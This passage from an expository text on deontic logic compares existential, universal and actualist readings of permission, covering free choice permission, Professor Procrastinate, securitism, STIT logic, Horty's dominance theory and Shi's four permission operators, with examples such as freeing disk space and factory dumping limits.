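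Anglberger and colleagues describe a different kind of gap, from the early days of sharing music over the internet. They say that until national copyright laws addressed the practice, sharing was neither obligatory nor forbidden, and neither sharing nor refraining was explicitly permitted. Describing the act more precisely would not have closed this gap, because the law did not yet cover music sharing.

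### Guarding the free choice principle

Governatori and Rotolo think the free choice principle is too strong even when it does not lead to explosion. Their counterexample is a dinner at which etiquette allows guests to eat or to talk, but forbids talking while eating. Once a guest is eating, the unrestricted principle implies that talking is permitted, but the rule against talking while eating forbids it.

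They do not want to abandon the principle altogether, because other rules may depend on the individual permissions. Suppose a shop lets customers whose clothes don't fit either exchange the item or keep it and get a refund of 10, but not both. Anyone who is permitted to exchange an item, and does so, must return it in the original packaging. Unless we can infer "you may exchange it" from "you may exchange it or have a refund", the packaging rule never applies.

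Their solution uses von Wright's distinction between what is merely not forbidden and what the norms explicitly permit. Two guarded rules replace free choice:

- If "α or β" is explicitly permitted and α is forbidden, then β is explicitly permitted.
- If "α or β" is explicitly permitted and neither α nor β is forbidden, then each of them is explicitly permitted.

Suppose the owner explicitly permits a choice among the three ways of freeing disk space. The first rule works like al-Hibri's inference, and lets the administrator cross off each forbidden way in turn. If that leaves deleting the cache and deleting the backups, and neither is forbidden, then by the second rule each is explicitly permitted on its own.

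To prevent an explosion, most of their six systems omit the rule that a permission for α yields a permission for "α or β". A limited version of the problem remains, because everything that is not forbidden becomes explicitly permitted if the norms explicitly permit "α or not α". One solution they mention is to rule out such empty permissions.

The guarded rules suit a reader who has the full list of prohibitions, such as a lawyer working through a statute. They cannot replace the universal reading, which makes the guards redundant. If every way of doing "α or β" is safe, then every way of doing α is safe, so α cannot be forbidden unless it is impossible. In Governatori and Rotolo's systems, however, the norms can permit a choice even though all but one of the alternatives are forbidden. The administrator then learns little more from the permission than under the existential reading, and must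 consult the prohibitions before acting.

### Changing what counts as doing "A or B"

Anglberger, Dong and Roy take the opposite approach. They keep the universal reading and reject free choice. This seems impossible, given the derivation above, but the derivation relies on an assumption that is easy to miss. They make it visible by stating permission directly in terms of performances:

**α is permitted** if, for every performance x, if x is a performance of α, then x is acceptable.

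Suppose "α or β" is permitted, and let x be any performance of α. To conclude that x is acceptable, we need to know that x is also a performance of "α or β". This assumption is called *additivity*. It holds in dynamic logic, where the performances of "α or β" include all those of α and all those of β. Without additivity, the universal reading no longer implies free choice.

They give three general reasons for doubting additivity. The first is that a statement about a type of action may concern only its normal instances. A normal walk home is not obviously a normal instance of "walking home or robbing a bank", since most people who walk home are in no position to rob a bank.

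The second is that some choices require both options to be available. Offering a customer baked oysters is not a way of offering a choice between baked oysters and pizza if the kitchen has no ingredients for pizza. They handle such cases with linear logic, which treats premises as resources that an inference can use up. Barker's *Free choice permission as resource-sensitive reasoning* (2010) had already used linear logic for permission, because someone who may eat an apple or a pear is not thereby permitted to eat both.

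The third reason is relevance. Additivity allows us to add any alternative, so that John's cigarette after lunch counts as an instance of "smoking, or walking and not walking". Anglberger, Dong and Roy cite a small experiment by Gerhard Schurz with students untrained in logic. The students tended to reject valid inferences when the conclusion contained irrelevant parts, and to accept them when it did not. This is some evidence that people do not reason by additivity. But the experiment tested inferences in general, not whether people take "you may do A or B" as permission for each, and Anglberger, Dong and Roy leave open whether the result extends to descriptions of actions.

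They also point out that additivity fails in "deliberative stit" logic, an established theory of agency in which "stit" stands for "sees to it that". In this logic, an agent sees to something only if the agent's choice guarantees it and it could have been otherwise. An administrator can see to it that the disk has free space, but nobody can see to it that the disk either has free space or doesn't, because that is true whatever anyone does.

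These examples show that "A or B" can describe an action in more than one way. But the proposal gives up free choice, which helped make the universal reading attractive. If I am told that I may have an apple or a pear, I want to be able to take the apple, and without free choice the permission may not cover this.

Dong proposes a compromise that retains part of the principle. One action is a *licensed instance* of another if performing it is a way of performing the other and it is otherwise licensed in the situation. Permission passes from a general action only to its licensed instances. Ordering lunch and not paying is a way of ordering lunch, but not a licensed one, so permission to order lunch does not extend to it. Similarly, a patient with stomach trouble who may eat one cookie does not get permission to eat several. *Open Reading and Free Choice Permission* (Roy, Dong and Gratzl 2019)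 develops a solution along these lines by combining logics that restrict how premises can be reused with logics in which new information can defeat a conclusion.

The word "licensed" creates a difficulty, because an agent who already knows which instances are licensed hardly needs the general permission, and an agent who doesn't know cannot tell how far the permission extends.

### Logics with both readings

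A logic can include two permission operators rather than one. Dong describes a system by Castro and Maibaum in which each possible performance of an action in a given situation is either allowed or not. The universal operator applies to an action when all its performances are allowed, and the existential operator applies when at least one is. A rule-writer can use the existential operator to check that the rules leave some allowed way of performing an action, and the universal operator to tell an agent that it may perform the action in any way.

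The two operators together can express obligation as the weakest permission. In Dong's translation, α is obligatory when every way of doing α is permitted (the universal operator) and no way of not doing α is permitted (the negation of the existential operator).

A related family of logics began with Krister Segerberg, who applied permission and prohibition directly to actions. In his models, some performances are permitted, some are forbidden, and none are both. An action is permitted if all its performances are permitted, and forbidden if all are forbidden. Some performances may be neither, so the models can represent gaps in the norms, as in the music-sharing case, as well as mixed actions.

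*Deontic Action Logics* (Areces, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) gives an algebraic version of this logic, which treats "or", "and" and "not" as operations, much as ordinary algebra treats addition and multiplication. A *deontic action algebra* consists of an algebra of actions, an algebra of formulas, and two functions, one taking each action to the formula meaning that it is permitted and the other to the formula meaning that it is forbidden. Because these parts are separate, logicians can replace one without rebuilding the rest. For example, they can use an algebra of formulas in which "p or not p" is not always true, which suits a legal system that accepts a claim only when there is evidence for it.

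In such an algebra, the permitted actions form an *ideal*. This is a set of actions with two properties:

1. If it contains α and β, it contains "α or β".
2. If it contains α, it contains "α and β together", for any β.

Both properties follow from the law that "α or β" is permitted exactly when α and β are both permitted. The first is half of that law. The second follows from the other half, because α is the same action as "α, or α and β together", since the second option adds no new performances. So if α is permitted, "α and β together" is permitted too. The same proof shows that the forbidden actions form an ideal, and the only action that is both permitted and forbidden is the impossible one.

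Existentially permitted actions do not form an ideal, because they lack the second property. Firing a gun is existentially permitted if one may fire it in the air, but firing it at the president is not.

The disk example gives a small ideal if emptying the cache, deleting the backups and wiping the folder are treated as three separate performances, exactly one of which the agent carries out. There are eight actions, one for each set of performances, with the empty set as the impossible action. If a second copy of the backups exists, four of the eight are universally permitted: the impossible action, "empty the cache", "delete the backups" and "empty the cache or delete the backups". The last of these is the largest action in the ideal, so it is the weakest permission in Anglberger and colleagues' sense. If the second copy disappears, only the impossible action and "empty the cache" remain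 permitted.

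## The view that the way actually taken decides

Neither the existential nor the universal reading depends on what the agent is like. Suppose one administrator always frees disk space by emptying the cache, while a careless colleague always wipes the largest shared folder. Both have the same ways of freeing space, so each reading gives them the same verdict, although only the careless one would do any harm. A third position looks at the way the agent would in fact take:

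**The agent may do α if, were the agent to do α, the result would be a safe state.**

On this view, the careful administrator may free disk space and the careless one may not.

This position lies between the other two in strictness. If every way of performing an action is safe, so is the way the agent would take, and if that way is safe, at least one way is. So the three positions can disagree about a performable action only if it is mixed, and this one permits a mixed action exactly when the agent would perform it safely.

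Permissions of this kind do not carry over from one description of an action to another. The careless administrator may empty the cache but may not free disk space, so these permissions, unlike existential ones, do not pass from a specific action to a general one. The careful administrator may free disk space but may not wipe the folder, so, unlike universal permissions, they do not pass from a general action to a specific one either. The free choice principle also fails, because the careful administrator may "empty the cache or wipe the folder" but may not wipe the folder.

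Philosophers have developed this position mainly in ethics, in the debate between *actualism* and *possibilism*. The standard cases concern what an agent does later. For example, there are several ways of accepting an invitation because the agent may do different things after accepting.

### Professor Procrastinate

Holly Smith, who then published as Holly Goldman, introduced the standard case in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a version of it in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. If he accepts, he can write the review, and nothing outside him will prevent it. But he would not write it, because he would keep putting it off. There are three possible outcomes, from best to worst:

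1. He accepts and writes the review.
2. He declines, and somebody less qualified reviews the book.
3. He accepts and does not write the review, so the book goes unreviewed.

Both sides accept all of this, including that he *can* write the review and that he *would not*. They disagree about which of these facts settles whether he ought to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives definitions that come to this:

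- **Possibilism:** an agent ought to do something if it is part of the best course of action that the agent can follow over the rest of their life.
- **Actualism:** an agent ought to do something if what would happen if they did it is better than what would happen if they did anything else instead.

Possibilists hold that Procrastinate ought to accept, because the best course open to him begins with accepting. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because he would bring about the third outcome if he accepted and the second if he declined.

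Possibilism closely resembles existential permission. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal, who defended early versions of it around 1970, held that an act is permissible exactly when it is part of some course of action that would do the most good of those available. If "safe" is true only of the best outcomes the agent can reach, this condition is ⟨α⟩safe. But possibilists set a very high standard of safety. An ordinary existential rule might also let Procrastinate decline, since the book would still get a review.

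A strict "every way" rule also gives different verdicts under different standards of safety. Suppose a state is safe if somebody reviews the book on time. Then Procrastinate may decline, but he may not accept, because one way of accepting is to accept and never write. This matches the actualist verdict, but the rule would also forbid the most conscientious reviewer in the field to accept, since she too *could* fail to write. An actualist would let her accept. If only the best outcome counts as safe, the rule permits neither accepting nor declining, but only the longer action "accept and write the review".

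### Possibilism and the worst outcome

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster. If Procrastinate accepts, as possibilists say he ought to, he brings about the worst of the three outcomes, in which the book goes unreviewed. Possibilism implies that he ought to accept however high the stakes are, even if somebody would die because the review never arrived.

Possibilists reply by distinguishing unconditional obligations from conditional ones. Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, but he also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that he would not write. This gives him sensible guidance. The prediction that he would not write no longer affects his unconditional obligation, but he still needs it to decide how to answer the invitation, and possibilism was supposed to do without it.

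A related objection is that a friend who knows Procrastinate well should surely tell him to decline, which suggests that he ought to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, agrees that the friend should say this but denies that the advice is true. He compares the case to that of a child who always does the opposite of what we say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should not tell the child to turn right, even though the child ought to turn right. The comparison shows that the best advice can be false, but it is less clear that it fits Procrastinate, who would take the advice and could reasonably ask why it was false.

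Christopher Woodard argues from cases of self-interest. Smith would benefit from a flight, but she is afraid of flying and would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. It is hard to believe that she should ignore this and buy the ticket. If she shouldn't, Woodard asks, why should Procrastinate ignore the same kind of fact about himself? Michael Zimmerman, another possibilist, replies that the cases are alike because both agents control what they do later, so Smith should buy the ticket. This reply is consistent, but it accepts the verdict that Woodard finds implausible.

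Possibilism can also be too permissive, and existential permission has the same weakness. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andy can play video games or read Peter Singer on charity this evening, and either way he can give his spare income to charity tomorrow. These two courses are equally good, and no other course is better. But Andy would give the money only if he read this evening. Under possibilism he may play video games, because one of the best courses open to him starts that way.

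### Actualism and the agent's vices

The main objection to actualism is that it lets agents escape obligations by being bad. *Actualism and possibilism* (Zimmerman 1996) describes Rick, who is invited to review but would not submit his review on time, perhaps because he is lazy or has taken on too many other tasks. Zimmerman's own theory implies that Rick ought to accept. On actualism, Rick may decline, and in fact ought to, because he would not do the work. A harder-working colleague with the same invitation would have to accept and write the review. The excuse seems even worse if Rick would miss the deadline intentionally.

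More extreme cases make actualism look worse. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but will kill nobody else if he kills one person today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

Actualists reply that ignoring the prediction would be worse. Accepting is part of both the best and the worst courses Procrastinate can follow, and he would follow the worst. That is a good reason for him to decline, but it does not fully answer the objection that he ought to do more than decline and that his laziness should not reduce his obligation.

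Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism partly meets this objection. They hold that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write. The two claims concern different sets of options. If he is choosing between yes and no, no is better, but if he is choosing among whole courses of action, the best is to say yes and write, so he still has an obligation to do that despite his laziness. However, they must reject a principle many philosophers find obvious, that somebody who ought to do A and B ought to do A, because they deny that Procrastinate ought to say yes.

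Comparing different sets of options also produces odd verdicts about broadly described actions. Suppose somebody can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and would kill someone if they did not gamble. If the options are "gamble" and "don't gamble", they ought to gamble, although going to work would be better than either gambling or killing. This is because "don't gamble" is a mixed action, and the comparison counts only the way this person would perform it. Jackson and Pargetter can add that the person ought to go to work when all three options are compared. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a blog post that favours actualism, concludes that the remaining disagreement is only about what the English question "Ought I to do this or not?" means. That seems right as long as everyone knows which options are being compared, but somebody who hears only "you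 ought to gamble" would be badly misled.

### Securitism

Smith herself noticed in 1978 that simple actualism goes wrong when an agent does two things at once. In her example, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. The best thing she can do is stay in her lane and not accelerate. But she is going to change lanes without accelerating, which will disrupt traffic more than changing lanes while accelerating.

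1. Since she is going to change lanes, it seems that she should accelerate.
2. Since she is not going to accelerate, it seems that she should stay in her lane.
3. If she follows both pieces of advice, she drives into the back of the truck.

The mistake is to treat as fixed something Jones is choosing at that moment. Smith concluded that we should compare complete descriptions of what the agent can do now, without taking the agent's present choices as given.

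Douglas Portmore's *securitism* develops this idea. In *What Are Our Options?*, he argues that an agent's options at a given time are only the courses "scrupulously securable" at that time. Roughly, a course is securable if the agent could now form an intention that would lead them to carry it out. It is scrupulously securable if the agent's other attitudes would also be permissible. Suppose that in the afternoon Doug could ensure he will eat a healthy dinner only by irrationally convincing himself that his life depends on it. Then a healthy dinner is not yet an option for him. On securitism, an act is permissible if at least one of the best securable courses includes it.

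Securitism therefore combines parts of the other views. As on the existential reading, *some* present intention that would lead to a good result is enough. But as on actualism, whether an intention would lead there depends on what the agent *would* do later.

Whether Procrastinate ought to accept depends on why he would not write. If he would put off the review whatever he resolved now, then "accept and write" is not securable, and he ought to decline. In a variant adapted from Portmore, he has already decided not to write, so his accepting would be a false promise. But if he sincerely resolved now to accept and write, he would do both, so he ought to accept. A simple actualist would still tell him to decline, because his accepting would in fact be a false promise. The table adds a reliable professor for comparison. In its last column, a state is safe if the book gets a review on time.

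| The professor | Possibilism | Simple actualism | Securitism | Every way must be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would not write, whatever he resolves now | Accept | Decline | Decline | May not accept |
| Would accept falsely, but would write if he resolved to | Accept | Decline | Accept | May not accept |
| Would accept and write | Accept | Accept | Accept | May not accept |

Securitism removes the worst excuse for escaping an obligation, which is that the agent plans to break it. But a professor whose resolutions never last still escapes the obligation. Jean-Paul Vessel, in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2015), classifies the view as a new form of actualism and rejects it. Securitists answer that agents should plan around future conduct that no present intention can change, just as they would plan around another person's conduct.

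Jacob Ross objects that securitism can make obligations change over time. Sally knows that kidnappers will corrupt her character, and that in five years she will kill either one person or two, depending on what she resolves now. She will still be able to refrain from killing anyone when the time comes. On securitism, the best course she can secure now includes killing one person in five years, but at that point she ought to kill nobody. Ross proposes instead that at every time she ought to do the best she can at that time, taking as fixed only what is not up to her then.

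Some philosophers prefer to use two kinds of "ought", one moral and one practical. Cohen and Timmerman defend such a view, which they call hybridism, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*. Timmerman explains in a short introduction to the debate that the practical "ought" takes account of an agent's failings, so in this sense she sometimes ought to do something wrong now to stop herself doing something worse later. Procrastinate can then decline for practical reasons, even though declining is still not morally right.

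### Relying on a prediction

To apply the existential or universal reading, we need to know the ways of performing an action and which of them are safe. Actualism also requires predicting what the agent would do, and securitism requires predicting what the agent would do given each intention they could form. An owner who posts a notice for all administrators cannot apply actualism or securitism without knowing who will read it. But under both views, the owner can ignore disastrous ways of freeing disk space that no administrator would ever use.

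The verdict also changes with the agent's habits. If Procrastinate gets into the habit of starting reviews on the day he accepts them, he is permitted to accept the next invitation, even though his options and their results are the same as before.

Jackson and Pargetter rely on this to defend their claim that Procrastinate ought to say no and also ought to say yes and write. He cannot do both, but he would meet all his obligations if he said yes and wrote. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they point out that he ought to say no only because he would not write. If he did say yes and write, that reason would be false, and so it would also be false that he ought to have said no.

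*Chancy Decisions*, a post on the same blog as *The Stakes*, objects that this defence needs a definite fact about what Procrastinate would do. If we know only that he is overwhelmingly likely not to write, that likelihood is the same even if he does say yes and write the review, so he still ought to have said no. The post therefore drops the obligation to "say yes and write", on the grounds that nobody can perform a whole sequence of actions at once for reasons. On this view, Procrastinate ought to say no, though it would be good if he said yes and then, against the odds, wrote the review.

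A further difficulty arises when agents make the prediction about themselves. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues that predicting what you will do differs from deciding what to do. Both give you a view of your future, but a prediction rests on evidence about what is likely, and a decision rests on your reasons for acting. In the paper's example, you volunteer to let neuroscientists implant a chip that controls your thoughts, and they tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You can predict the walk without having decided to take it.

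Procrastinate has no chip in his brain, so if he declines the review because he "won't write it", he is using his record as evidence about something he could still decide. On securitism, he may do this only if no resolution he could make now would lead him to write the review. His friend can rely on the record more freely, because the friend doesn't decide whether Procrastinate writes it.

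## When other agents or chance settle the outcome

Professor Procrastinate's own choices settle whether he writes his review, because nothing else would stop him. Most agents have less control. An administrator who deletes the old backups has chosen how to free disk space, but the outcome depends on whether a colleague deletes the second copy and whether the drive holding it fails.

The phrases "some way" and "every way" do not separate the agent's choice of how to perform an action from the outcome that other agents or chance then settle. The diamond and box formulas do not separate them either, because each arrow in a transition system represents both a performance and its outcome.

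### Four tests

The two questions come apart if each way has its own name. Let a₁ be emptying the cache, a₂ deleting the old backups and a₃ wiping the shared folder, so that "free disk space" is a₁ ∪ a₂ ∪ a₃. As before, a₁ is always safe and a₃ never is, but a₂ can now end either way. "Some" or "every" can now apply to the performances and, separately, to the outcomes of each performance. In the names of the four resulting tests, the first word is about performances and the second about outcomes:

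- **Some–some:** ⟨a₁⟩safe ∨ ⟨a₂⟩safe ∨ ⟨a₃⟩safe. At least one performance could end safely.
- **Some–every:** [a₁]safe ∨ [a₂]safe ∨ [a₃]safe. At least one performance is certain to end safely.
- **Every–some:** ⟨a₁⟩safe ∧ ⟨a₂⟩safe ∧ ⟨a₃⟩safe. Every performance could end safely.
- **Every–every:** [a₁]safe ∧ [a₂]safe ∧ [a₃]safe. Every performance is certain to end safely.

The laws for choice make some–some equivalent to ⟨α⟩safe and every–every equivalent to [α]safe, where α is the whole action. The other two tests need the separate names. The table shows the results of all four tests for five descriptions, each covering a different set of ways to act, assuming that the agent can act in every way listed.

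| Action | Ways | Some–some | Some–every | Every–some | Every–every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the cache | {1} | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete old backups | {2} | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Free space without touching the shared folder | {1, 2} | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Free space without touching the cache | {2, 3} | Yes | No | No | No |
| Free disk space | {1, 2, 3} | Yes | Yes | No | No |

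No two rows are the same, and the only other possible combination is four noes, which is the result for wiping the shared folder. Neither of the two middle tests implies the other, because deleting the backups passes every–some but fails some–every, and "free disk space" does the reverse.

For an agent that controls its choice but not the outcome, some–every is the natural version of the existential reading. That reading was appealing because the agent could pick the safe way, but an agent cannot pick an outcome. An administrator told to free space without touching the cache has no option that is certain to end well, so the instruction fails some–every even though it satisfies some–some.

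The argument about rules that trap the agent also depends on the some–every version. If an obligatory action passes some–every, the agent can fulfil the obligation and be sure of avoiding a violation. If it passes only some–some, the agent may do everything right and still end in a violation, for example because the colleague deleted the second copy.

Every–some suits situations in which somebody else can respond after the agent has acted. Suppose the server's owner cannot control how the administrator frees space but can protect the second copy once the backups are gone. The owner can then accept an action if every way of performing it leaves some response that leads to a good outcome. "Free space without touching the shared folder" qualifies, but "free disk space" does not, because the administrator could delete the shared folder and no response would restore it.

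### Seeing to it that

Logicians have a standard framework for separating an agent's choice from its outcome, called STIT ("sees to it that") logic, of which deliberative stit is one version. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced it in the 1980s. In its original form, time is a tree that branches towards the future, and an agent's choice at a moment rules out some of the branches. Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, uses a simpler version without time, which has three main parts:

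- a set of possible outcomes;
- for each agent, a division of those outcomes into separate groups, where each group is one choice open to the agent;
- the condition that every choice of each agent is compatible with every combination of choices by the others.

An agent sees to it that φ if φ is true in every outcome of the choice the agent makes. In Bentzen's illustration, one agent has four choices. The first leads to one of two good outcomes, the second to a good or a bad one, and the third to a bad one. The fourth leads to either the best outcome or the worst. The agent sees to it that something good happens only by making the first choice.

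The first three choices resemble the three ways of freeing disk space. An action passes some–every if at least one of the choices it covers guarantees a safe result.

The compatibility condition is called the independence of agents. It means that however the administrator chooses to free space, that choice cannot stop the colleague from deleting the second copy at the same moment. If the administrator could lock the copy beforehand, the model would have to represent the locking as happening at an earlier moment.

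The requirement of a guarantee can be too strict for assigning blame. John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) built a theory of obligation on STIT. In a review also titled *Agency and Deontic Logic*, McNamara describes someone who fires a gun at a person and hits them, although a random gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course. No choice guaranteed the hit, so on this analysis the shooter did not see to it that the victim was hit. McNamara remarks that this "smacks of getting away with murder".

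A rule against seeing to it that data is lost would still allow the administrator to delete the backups, since the second copy might survive. A cautious rule-writer has to require the agent to see to it that no data is lost, which is a much stronger demand.

### Horty's gamble

An example in Horty's book gives a reason not to count a lucky outcome as a safe way of performing an action. You have 5 dollars and can keep or bet them. If you win, you end up with 10 dollars, and if you lose, you end up with nothing. Only the money matters, and the example ignores probabilities.

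On an established approach in deontic logic, something ought to be the case if it is true in all the best possible worlds. In the best world here you end with 10 dollars, which requires you to gamble, so it ought to be that you gamble. Most people would deny that you have this obligation. In *Agency and Deontic Logic*, another review of the book, Bartha (2002) finds it doubly strange that the conclusion would hold whatever the odds, even if the chance of winning were one in a million.

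The some–some test has the same fault. If a state counts as safe when you end with at least 5 dollars, keeping the money passes all four tests, but gambling still passes some–some because you might win. If a state counts as safe only when you end with 10 dollars, gambling still passes some–some and keeping the money fails it, so anyone who used some–some to decide what is permitted would have to forbid keeping the money. Gambling fails the some–every test under both standards. Keeping the money also fails it under the higher standard, which is correct because no action guarantees 10 dollars.

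McNamara questions whether the example refutes the established approach. The argument assumes that if something ought to be the case, then whatever it requires ought to be the case too. You ought to end with 10, and that requires gambling, so you ought to gamble. Many logicians doubt this principle, and without it the argument fails. The objection to some–some does not depend on the principle, since that test directly counts gambling as permissible because it could win.

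### Dominance

Horty's own theory compares actions without using probabilities, because he thinks probabilities for outcomes are often unavailable or meaningless, especially when other agents' choices are involved. Simplified a little, it works as follows:

1. List every combination of choices that the other agents might make.
2. Action A is *at least as good as* action B if, under each combination, every outcome of A is at least as good as every outcome of B.
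3. A *dominates* B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A.
4. An action is permitted if no other available action dominates it.
5. The agent ought to bring about a result if every permitted action guarantees that result.

In the gambling example, we can treat the bet as another agent. Gambling gives you 10 if the bet comes up in your favour and nothing otherwise, while keeping gives you 5 either way. Neither action dominates the other, so the theory permits both and requires neither, which removes the supposed obligation to gamble.

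That seems right for 5 dollars, but less so for larger stakes. Bartha points out that if the bookmaker's money counts as much as yours, all the outcomes are equally good. He therefore suggests a case where a decision-maker can ban or allow research that might produce cheap energy or a nuclear disaster. Here too neither option dominates the other, so the theory permits allowing the research, while a rule that required the decision-maker to eliminate any risk of disaster would forbid it.

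Dominance behaves more like a safety test if outcomes have only two values, 1 for a safe state and 0 for a violation:

| | Second copy survives | Second copy is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Empty the cache | 1 | 1 |
| Delete old backups | 1 | 0 |
| Wipe the shared folder | 0 | 0 |

Emptying the cache dominates the other two, so it is the only permitted way. With these values, whenever at least one available way guarantees safety, dominance permits all and only the ways that guarantee it. This pattern did not appear in the gamble, because the chance of ending with $10 could make up for the risk of ending with nothing.

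If the cache is off limits, however, deleting the backups dominates wiping the folder and becomes permitted, although it may destroy the last copy. Van De Putte notes in *Free choice permission in STIT* that an agent with finitely many choices always has at least one permitted choice under this kind of test. That is useful if the agent has to do something. If it doesn't, the available actions should include leaving the disk alone. If that is safe, it dominates deleting the backups, which is then no longer permitted.

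McNamara's main objection is that dominance produces too few obligations. Suppose you have promised to be somewhere and can only get there by car. At any junction, another driver could run a red light and kill you. Driving therefore does not dominate staying at home, so on the dominance account you have no obligation to keep the appointment.

The same problem affects some–every. Almost no action is *certain* to end safely, so if the model includes every remote possibility, the test will permit almost nothing. Somebody has to decide which possibilities to leave out, or replace the requirement of certainty with a numerical limit on risk.

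### Two apples and a napkin

On Van De Putte's definition, an agent may see to it that φ if at least one undominated choice guarantees φ. He illustrates the need for this definition with two people and a basket containing two apples. Each person can take an apple or leave it. It is acceptable for one of them to take an apple, but not for both to, perhaps because a third person should still find one.

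On the ordinary existential definition, each person may take an apple, because in some acceptable outcome that person takes one and the other does not. But if both act on this permission, they break the rule. On Van De Putte's definition, neither may take an apple, because leaving dominates taking. Leaving is acceptable whatever the other person does, but taking is acceptable only if the other person takes nothing.

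The stricter definition prevents the violation, but if both people follow it, an apple that one of them could have had stays in the basket. Van De Putte suggests that someone who really wants an apple should talk to the other person to coordinate.

His definition is less strict than every–every. In another example, anyone who takes an apple must also take a napkin. You may take an apple, even though taking one without a napkin is a violation, because taking one with a napkin is an undominated choice. The existential reading applies to what the agent controls, but not to what another person controls.

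### Shi's four permissions

Shi combines the same two distinctions in a logic for several agents. In the river example, where the older factory may dump up to 60 grams a day and the fish die above a total of 100, the new factory has three ranges:

- **Up to 40 grams:** this *ensures* that the fish survive, because the total cannot exceed 100.
- **More than 40 and up to 100 grams:** this *admits of* survival but does not ensure it.
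- **More than 100 grams:** the fish die whatever the older factory does.

An action ensures a result exactly when the opposite result is impossible once the action is performed. If the city permits the new factory to dump any amount "as long as the fish is not killed", the limit could be 40 grams if the dumping must ensure that the fish survives, or 100 if it must only leave survival possible.

In Shi's models, each agent has a list of permitted actions in each state, and the list is never empty. Four operators connect this list with a result φ:

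- **WE φ** (weak permission to ensure): some permitted action ensures φ.
- **WA φ** (weak permission to admit): some permitted action admits of φ.
- **SE φ** (strong permission to ensure): every action that ensures φ is permitted.
- **SA φ** (strong permission to admit): every action that admits of φ is permitted.

Shi illustrates the weak operators with a contract that requires the new factory to dump a minimum amount. If the minimum is 30 grams, WE is true of the fish's survival because the factory may dump 35 grams, which ensures survival. If the minimum is 50 grams, WE is false because no permitted amount ensures survival, but WA is still true.

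The strong operators, SE and SA, state which actions are permitted rather than test whether a given action is safe. They do not settle whether other actions are permitted. SE would be true of the fish's survival even if the factory were permitted to dump 500 grams, as long as every amount up to 40 was permitted too. Shi says that under the SE interpretation of the city's rule the factory should not dump more than 40 grams, but that conclusion also requires that *only* amounts up to 40 are permitted. This further condition is ¬WA ¬φ, which means that no permitted action could result in the fish dying.

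The weak operators are enough to express the four tests in the first table. If the list of permitted actions contains exactly the ways that a description covers, then some–some is WA safe and some–every is WE safe. Every–some is ¬WE ¬safe, which means that no way on the list is certain to end badly. Every–every is ¬WA ¬safe, which means that no way on the list could end badly.

With one agent and no chance, ensuring and admitting coincide, so WE is equivalent to WA and SE to SA, which leaves two distinct operators. In the general case, Shi proves that none of the four can be defined from the other three. The proof for each operator uses a model in which formulas without that operator can pick out only certain sets of states, while a formula with it picks out a different set. The proofs use two agents, but they also work for one agent if chance replaces the other.

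Negation can define "ensures" from "admits of", but it can't define one of the four operators from another, because each operator also contains a "some" or "every" that ranges over actions, and negation reverses that too. To deny that some permitted action admits of the fish dying is to say that *every* permitted action ensures survival, whereas WE means only that *some* permitted action does. A language for writing rules would therefore lose something if it left out any of the four operators.

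Shi also translates the operators into STIT logic. WE φ becomes "it is possible that the agent's action is permitted and sees to it that φ holds next". SE φ becomes "necessarily, if the agent's action sees to it that φ holds next, that action is permitted". The first follows Anderson's existential definition and the second follows van Benthem's universal one, with "sees to it that" added to each.

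A computer can check these formulas efficiently once it has the model. To find all the states in which a formula is true takes time of order

|φ| · (|S| + |M| + |Δ|),

where |φ| is the length of the formula, |S| the number of states, |M| the number of transitions and |Δ| the number of available actions, counted for each agent in each state. The time therefore grows only in proportion to the size of the model. But the model itself can be very large, because it needs at least one transition for every combination of the agents' actions. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 combinations in a single state.

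### Who controls the rest, and when it becomes known

The choice between "ensures" and "admits of" depends first on who controls the part of the outcome that the agent does not. If another agent controls it and will cooperate, a permission to admit can be enough, provided that somebody secures the cooperation. If the older factory agrees to dump no more than 40 grams and keeps to it, the new one can dump 60 and still ensure that the fish survive.

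Without an agreement, two agents can each respect a permission to admit and still cause harm together. The new factory may dump 100 grams because the older one might dump nothing, and the older one may dump 60 because the new one might dump 40 or less. If both do so, the total is 160 grams. A permission to ensure avoids this, but it places the burden on the new factory, and the limit of 40 grams is correct only because the older factory cannot exceed 60.

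An agent cannot make an agreement with chance, and an opponent will not keep one, so in both cases the agent has reason to look for an action that ensures safety. If the outcome depends on the agent's own later conduct, the dispute between actualists and possibilists applies instead.

It also matters when the outcome is settled. *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit 2017) develops a version of STIT to handle puzzles about facts that are already settled but hidden from the agent. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca 2018) describes one such puzzle, in which a coin has already landed but the bettor cannot see it. A correct bet pays 10 euros, a wrong one pays nothing, and not betting pays 5.

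If the coin shows heads, betting on heads dominates the other options, and if it shows tails, betting on tails does. Horty's theory therefore implies that the bettor ought to gamble either way, and the bettor can work this out without seeing the coin. This is the same bad advice as in the original gambling example. The some–every test also fails. If a win counts as safe, "place a bet" passes because one of the two bets is certain to win, but the bettor cannot tell which. Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, in *Doing without action types*, describe such an agent as having the causal but not the epistemic ability to guarantee the result.

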